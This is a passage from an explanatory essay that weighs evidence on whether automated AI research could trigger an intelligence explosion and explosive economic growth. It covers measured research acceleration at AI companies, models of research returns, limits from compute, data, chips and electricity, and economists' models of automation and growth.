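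METR mainly measured how fast Anthropic's scores rose on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

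Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

A doubling of the pace is a large effect, but much smaller than the fourfold gain staff reported in April. If AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, it added a little less than one extra year of progress per year. The finding does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because AI companies have also been expanding their staff and computing power.

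Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, found that the best scores began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. New methods like this can speed up progress temporarily. METR thinks causes other than AI probably also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

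Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. This would require AI to do new kinds of work as well as more of what it does now. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

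OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But running time is an input to research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such numbers suggest. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

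AI also appears to be getting better at research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that compared Claude's research decisions with people's. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. If this continues, people will have less of the work left to do, and the gain from each further improvement in AI should rise. But OpenAI also expects that as AI takes over the easier tasks, the ones that resist automation will take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

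### Better AI researchers and cheaper ones

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks and lets AI improve in capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, and doing a task better also counts as an efficiency gain.

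An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need people slow progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow. In the long run, the slower of the two determines the rate of progress. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, similar to the return to research, and both must be above one for an explosion.

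Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient, giving the most weight to the fall in computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, about 3.2-fold a year. The combined estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

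The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Being able to complete longer tasks matters only to the extent that research consists of them, so Tadepalli also estimates how work is spread across tasks of different lengths. By this estimate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

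| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above one | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of simulations. There were no explosions in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth had one.

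Reasonable changes to the inputs move the efficiency return across the threshold. If Tadepalli had used only the science-test estimate, the return would have been about 1.36. If research inputs had included the computing power for experiments, which by Tadepalli's upper estimate makes them more than triple each year, it would have been 0.8. The capability estimate looks further from the threshold, but the spread of task lengths behind it depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

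The model also leaves out some important possibilities. It includes computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot slow them down. Because people always do some of the research in the model, it is unsuitable for a world of full automation. If AI became better than any human at choosing what to investigate, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency.

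Tadepalli's estimate of the return to research, 1.07, is almost the same as the estimate of 1 from Cunningham and colleagues. Tadepalli's result looks more favourable to an explosion because it treats improvements in AI as adding more to research effort. It applies to the long run, when AI does nearly all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues rely on what staff reported while people still did essential parts of the work, and under those conditions doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The results are compatible, since a feedback loop that is too weak to cause an explosion now could become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

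The method used by Cunningham and colleagues needs few assumptions about how research works, but it depends on a number that hardly anyone has measured well. Tadepalli's method can use years of data on prices and task lengths, but only by assuming that past rates of improvement will hold when AI does most of the research.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

Nearly all of these measurements come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Improving an algorithm is often such a task, because a researcher can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but running a hospital or judging a business plan is not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine how useful AI is in the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities to improve, so AI research could speed up while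 most other abilities improved at an ordinary pace.

The gains may be uneven even within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total falls only by about half, and further work on that step saves almost nothing. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, better code can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows until the slower parts catch up.

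In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed imagines a data centre full of AI researchers that improve their successors by testing them on benchmarks. The successors' scores would rise sharply, but much of the improvement would not carry over to the world outside the data centre.

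His main reason is that skill requires practice, and AI companies lack the material for their models to practise most jobs. Programming is an exception because the internet has a vast amount of code, which is the product of the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help without examples of the right kind.

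Reed argues that simulation would not fill the gap, because AI researchers could not tell whether a simulated negotiation or election was realistic without comparing it with real ones. Some of the information also does not exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers want a product until they can buy it. Reed adds that benchmark results can mislead, citing a popular programming test on which the people who maintain the software would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. He concludes that AI will become good at most jobs only by doing them, through slow and expensive use across the economy.

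The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute his argument, since a computer can check a proof. But his argument does little to rule out the narrow feedback loop. AI companies have plenty of AI research to practise on, and an AI that was superhuman only at programming, mathematics and machine learning could still be extremely powerful.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest how narrow gains could lead to broad ones. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, an AI system might discover a way to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while in use. It could then learn new skills on the job, much as a person does. Reed replies that AI researchers could not identify the best learning method without a wide variety of real problems to test it on.

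The spillover does not require as much as this reply assumes. A learning method can be useful without being the best possible one, and people learn law and programming with brains that evolved long before either existed. AI companies also get a steady supply of real problems from their customers. Reed's argument is stronger as a reason to expect a delay between narrow and broad gains. Even an AI that learned as quickly as a person would need time to practise unfamiliar work, although one copy could then pass on what it learned to all the others.

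## Computing power, experiments and data as limits

The estimates of the return to research come from years in which AI companies also bought far more chips and collected far more data. An explosion in AI capability driven by software alone would have to happen without most of that growth, because chip factories take years to build. Even with unlimited AI labour, research could stall for lack of computing power, experiments or data.

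### Three uses of computing power

AI companies use computing power to train new models, to run experiments that show which ideas work, and to run the AI systems that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. AI companies have published almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI systems that help with research.

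Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't give them more chips to experiment with. If each AI researcher needed a thousandth of the computing power to run, a company could run a thousand times as many, but each would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas as before.

A company could also move chips from serving customers to research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025. Moving all of it to research would have roughly doubled the computing power for research, but OpenAI could have done this only once, and it would have lost revenue that helps pay for chips.

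### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. In Jones's equation for the production of ideas, they replaced labour with a combination of labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *K*:

*F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

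Here *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, and *γ* (gamma) is the weight of computing power. *L* includes AI labour, which grows as software improves, while *K* stays fixed. The condition for an explosion depends on *σ*, and on the earlier parameters for duplicated work, *λ*, and for ideas getting harder to find, *β*:

- If *σ* is above 1, *λ* must be greater than *β*. This is the same threshold as in the model without experiments.
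- If *σ* is exactly 1, (1 − *γ*) × *λ* must be greater than *β*. Extra labour always helps, but less than before.
- If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour there is. An explosion then requires *β* to be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

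Suppose research labour rises tenfold while computing power stays the same, the two inputs have equal weight, and no work is duplicated. If labour can easily replace computing power (*σ* = 2), research effort rises to (½ + ½√10)², or 4.3 times its old level. If it can't easily do so (*σ* = ½), research effort rises to only 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10), or 1.8 times its old level, and the gap between the two cases widens as labour increases further.

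| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 266 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If progress could speed up at most twofold, advances that would take a decade at today's pace would still take at least five years. If the limit were 32-fold, they could take less than four months. Progress would be slower in both cases if new ideas became harder to find.

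Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. Using this method, they estimated that *σ* was 2.58.

Their other method counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they could not do without these experiments. This method gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.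 An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates disagree because they measure different things, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company's research computing power was always a third of its training computing power. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which the second method needs to observe. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

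### Smaller and better experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that computing power would not hold AI research back until late in an explosion. Economists' estimates for other industries imply that, with equipment fixed, unlimited labour could speed up output by a factor of between 2 and about 100, and by about 6 in US manufacturing. But these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

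Forethought, a research organisation, lists several ways abundant AI labour could save computing power. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make the code run faster. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed for each experiment on a model of a given capability. Over the past decade, the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that the world's chips could support fell sharply, but progress did not slow. It should have slowed if only experiments of that size were useful, so this is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is not close to zero.

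The calculated ceilings also depend on whether labour and computing power are in balance today. A commenter on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* pointed out that such a balance would be an astonishing coincidence, since computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If labour is the scarcer input, adding more of it would help more than if the two were balanced. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, reducing the weight of computing power from a half to a tenth raises the ceiling from 2 to 10.

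Forethought's essay estimates that the ceiling on the pace of progress is most likely 30 times today's pace or higher. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large explosion, in which a year or less of software improvements would match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power. The ceiling estimate is an informed guess based mainly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. It also depends heavily on small experiments being a good guide to large models.

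### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Small experiments can miss most of an algorithm's value. An earlier study estimated that AI algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Their separate effects multiply to 21.7, but the improvements overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

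Most of the remaining gain appears only at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the design it replaced at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computing power used in 2023 and got a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

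These results make a software-only explosion less likely for two reasons. If companies stopped adding computing power, existing algorithms would stop producing the extra gains that come with scale. Researchers would also struggle to find another advance as important as the transformer, since it might look unremarkable, or even worse than existing designs, in a small test.

The effect could be large enough to prevent acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as efficiency growth of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale, so progress at small scale is less than half as fast. Halving the return to research would cut even the estimate of 1.89 for language models to 0.95, just below the threshold. Forethought acknowledges in a later essay that this problem "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion; if it did, a takeoff would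 have to wait for more chips.

Past gains may have depended on scale partly because companies were looking for algorithms that suited their growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computing power stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. The 2023 figure is also uncertain, because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Extending the trend to much larger models turns a small error into a large one. Still, this objection has the best experimental support of any raised against a software-only explosion.

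### Progress that comes from better data

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, although he accepted that new algorithms had recently begun to matter more.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experimental test of this idea for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The experimenters combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, then compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

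Most of the data gains came from selecting better text from the same collection of web pages, and that cannot go on indefinitely. But the experiments were small, so they would have missed much of the benefit of algorithms that work best at scale. Careful selection also probably matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm.

AI could do much of the data work itself. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in response to the results that automated researchers could test ways of selecting data by training models on each selection. Companies can also improve models by means other than training on web text. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its main models for 18 months on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and improved them through later training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises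 tasks and receives a score for its attempts. This requires training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring them, and AI can help to build these.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the quantity of data is the least serious of the remaining potential problems, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Quality is harder to improve. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work and turn existing software into training tasks, but an AI more capable than those experts would have to make better examples for itself. It could do this by thinking for longer about each example, or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

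AI learns current techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If it invented a replacement for the transformer, it would have no such material to learn from, and it might be worse at using its invention than at using the old design. AI could write the missing material, but this would take time and computing power.

Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If successive rounds of improvement would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and each took 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each round would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought also thinks it unlikely that data problems would more than double the length of an intelligence explosion.

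This holds only if the handicap stays about the same from round to round. If the three rounds took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they would without it, perhaps because work further beyond human ability was much harder to check, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought offers no measurements to rule this out. However, machine learning gives quick feedback on whether new data helped, so data looks like a weaker limit on AI research than computing power does. A lack of data on skills such as research judgement could cause a longer delay before AI takes over that research. Forethought considers this plausible but does not quantify it.

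### The supply of chips and electricity

If software alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion, the pace depends on the supply of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, launched in 2022. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. If the total stock also grew 2.5 times a year, it would take about two and a half years to increase tenfold.

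The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world's stock has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. By then it and four competitors were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's central estimates, or roughly 40 per cent of the world's stock. If the five companies kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the stock tripled, as it did in 2025, they would need every AI chip in the world in a little over three years. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's stock.

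Chipmakers are already struggling to meet demand. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of computing power, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that the price of renting an H100 had risen by around 30 per cent since November, although the chip was four years old. The three main producers of memory chips had already sold most of their supply for 2026.

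The number of AI researchers that chips can run has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, and both have improved quickly. A hardware shortage may therefore limit training and experiments before it limits the number of AI researchers.

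The need for electricity has not yet stopped the growth in computing power. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Local opposition to data centres is a growing obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to at least 20 US projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

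A one-off loss of capacity causes only a short delay when capacity is growing this fast. If computing power doubles every nine months, losing a quarter of it sets growth back by less than four months, and losing half sets it back by nine. A lasting fall in the growth rate would matter much more. If computing power grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.5, a tenfold increase would take nearly six years.

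### How much the economy can spend

Spending on computing power cannot outgrow the economy for long. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, warns of running out of GDP, because productivity may grow too slowly to pay for ever-larger investments in AI research. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. If it kept tripling its spending every year, it would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029 and about $36 trillion in 2032, more than the US economy now produces in a year.

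Once spending could grow no faster than the economy, computing power would grow mainly through better and cheaper chips. Suppose each dollar bought a third more computing power every year, which is about how fast OpenAI's computing power per watt improved in 2024 and 2025. A tenfold increase in computing power would then take about eight years instead of two and a half. Research that depended on larger training runs would slow, and a takeoff that had not begun by the early 2030s could be delayed by five years or more.

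AI could postpone this limit by making the economy grow faster, but only if it did so before investors lost patience. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still pays for most of the companies' spending. The limit would also matter much less if AI researchers learned to make large gains with the chips they already had.

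## Why nearly every task would have to be automated

Rich economies grow slowly partly because labour, an essential input, hardly grows at all, and investment cannot produce more workers. The case for explosive economic growth is that investment can produce more machines, and AI and robots would let machines take the place of workers. The main case against it is that the tasks machines could not do would still limit production, even if AI capability had already exploded.

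### Growth when machines do all the work

With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a twentieth. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital (machines, buildings and equipment), and because of it a rich country cannot keep growing just by investing more. But if the bakery could buy robot bakers along with its ovens, it could double its output by doubling everything, as often as it liked.

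If machines do all the work and technology stands still, output grows at the same rate as capital. That rate is the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation, which is the share of capital that wears out each year. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses typical values for the United States: a saving rate of 20 per cent, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and depreciation of 5 per cent a year. Each dollar of capital then yields 40 cents of output a year. Of those 40 cents, 8 are invested, and 5 of the 8 replace worn-out capital, so capital grows by 3 per cent a year.

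The US economy already grows at about that rate, so replacing every worker would not be enough for explosive growth. The 3 per cent estimate also assumes that machines working alone would produce as much per dollar as machines and people now produce together. The first machines able to do every job might be too expensive to achieve this. For the economy to grow by 30 per cent a year at the same saving rate, each dollar of capital would have to yield $1.75 a year, more than four times as much as now. If the yield stayed the same, people would have to save 87.5 per cent of their income.

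Machines would probably keep improving, however. Trammell and Korinek describe output per unit of capital in a fully automated economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, the growth rate does too, and growth becomes faster than exponential.

Automation could also raise saving by shifting income to the owners of machines. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live off capital currently save more than people who live off wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine the risk that automation cuts wages too quickly and so reduces the workers' savings that help pay for it. The risk passes once income from machines and AI generates enough saving to pay for further automation. In their model, automating more tasks can bring that point closer even if it lowers output, provided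 it shifts enough income to owners who save.

### How cheap AI workers would have to be

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of economic growth under full automation. It first assumes that technology does not improve and that firms can buy AI workers, each as productive as the average American. Growth then exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. The paper puts the cost at about $15,000, the 2023 price of enough computing power to match one estimate of the human brain's. At that price, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough for growth to exceed 30 per cent.

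This result and the 3 per cent above come from the same kind of calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu get faster growth because a $15,000 machine that does a person's job is far more productive per dollar than today's capital. Ignoring depreciation, an economy that saves 20 per cent of its output and grows 30 per cent a year must get $1.50 of output a year from each dollar of capital.

Their cost estimate covers computing power and electricity but not a robot body, which much of the work would require. If a complete worker cost $50,000, the saving rate would have to be about 46 per cent. They also assume depreciation is far below 30 per cent a year. If capital lost 15 per cent of its value each year, perhaps because much of it was computer chips, a saving rate of 20 per cent would produce growth of 15 per cent instead of 30.

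Growth could be faster if machines also did the research. Doubling the number of machines would then double the effort going into both production and research, and output would more than double, because any number of machines can use the same idea at once. But ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' work implies a return to research of only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, far below the estimates for AI software. Even with that return, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as 1 per cent more capital raised output by more than 0.68 per cent.

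Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results rest on a knife-edge. Growth settles down if the combined returns to everything that investment can multiply are slightly below one, but output races towards infinity if they are slightly above it. The margin here is fairly wide, though. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources, which investment cannot multiply, at less than 5 per cent. If that share held, 1 per cent more capital would raise output by about 0.95 per cent, well above 0.68. Growth could also be very fast just short of the threshold. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with a resource share of 5 per cent and steady technological progress, full automation would raise the growth rate more than tenfold.

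In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson describes a historical feedback loop in which higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century, not within 15 years. Their models are good evidence that growth would be very fast if cheap machines could replace people in nearly every task, but they provide much less evidence about an economy in which machines can do only most tasks.

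### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In 1986, the failure of a small rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Economists use this example to show how a weak link can limit everything else, as happens in an economy when tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution below one).

Weak links also change what people spend money on. As machines improve at a task, it gets cheaper and takes up less of total spending, while tasks that improve slowly take up more. Overall growth then depends increasingly on those tasks. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Machines made farming vastly more productive, for example, and it shrank to a small part of the economy. Aghion and colleagues applied the idea to AI, and Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how much it matters.

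The history of computers suggests that computing power has so far been a poor substitute for other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income paid to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. However, for most of that period computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, and a machine that could switch to whatever work was scarce might be a better substitute.

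### What unlimited thinking would be worth

If a traveller spends a third of a journey's time on trains, making the trains infinitely fast would shorten the journey by a third and raise the average speed by a factor of 1.5. Faster trains could not raise it further, because the rest of the journey would take as long as before. Output behaves like this average speed when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*).

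The general formula follows the same steps. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each task adds to a sum that works like the journey time, and its part of the sum equals its share of costs. When a task becomes infinitely productive, its part falls to zero, leaving 1 − *s* of the original sum. The elasticity *σ* determines how strongly output responds to the shorter "journey":

*gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))*

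The exponent is 0.43 when *σ* is 0.3, 1 when it is 0.5, and 3 when it is 0.75. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
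| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited thinking at no cost would therefore raise output by only about 19 per cent (Jones and Tonetti give 18). Spread over a decade, that would add less than two percentage points a year to growth. Even if machines became infinitely productive in 95 per cent of the economy, output would rise less than fourfold.

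The result depends heavily on the elasticity, and the examples have changed from draft to draft. An early version quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* used 0.5 and found a 50 per cent gain in output from cognitive work. The March 2026 version used 0.3. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer gives a gain of 19 per cent even if cognitive work is half of all inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, automating that half would double output.

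Jones and Tonetti justify their low value by citing a survey of past research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. An elasticity of 0.75 between tasks therefore looks too high, but 0.5 is hard to rule out.

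More seriously, the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing. If they all moved to physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for physical work would double. With an elasticity of 0.3, the economy would then be about 48 per cent richer instead of 19 per cent. Retraining so many people would take years, and many of them would be worse at physical work than the people already doing it, so the true gain probably lies between 19 and 48 per cent, which is still well short of explosive growth.

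### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also asked how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. They estimate that since 1950 machines in US private business have become more productive at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs. After 20 years, a machine with that advantage does about twice as much for the same money.

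They then imagined that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving at the tasks they already did but took over no new ones. At least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023, meaning the growth that more workers and more capital do not explain, would have disappeared. The finding suggests that the spread of machines to new tasks matters more than how good they become at old ones. That is a reason to doubt that even brilliant AI would transform the economy if it were confined to a few fields.

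The weakest part of the calculation is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines performed. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector, such as engine assembly in the car industry, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did an average of about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

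Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and plan to repeat it many times to see how consistent the answers are. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main result disappears. The share of lost growth also depends on the elasticity chosen, ranging from 57 per cent at 0.1 to 134 per cent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. In February 2026, according to Balsinde, *Past Automation and Future AI* put the contribution of automation at around half. The conclusion that growth required machines to keep taking on new tasks is plausible without any of these numbers, but the 87 per cent is not a reliable measurement.

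### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that make machines more productive. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. In one simulation, the whole economy continues to automate as US private business has since 1950. In the other, it behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster.

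| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | steady growth of about 19% | infinite income around 2060 |

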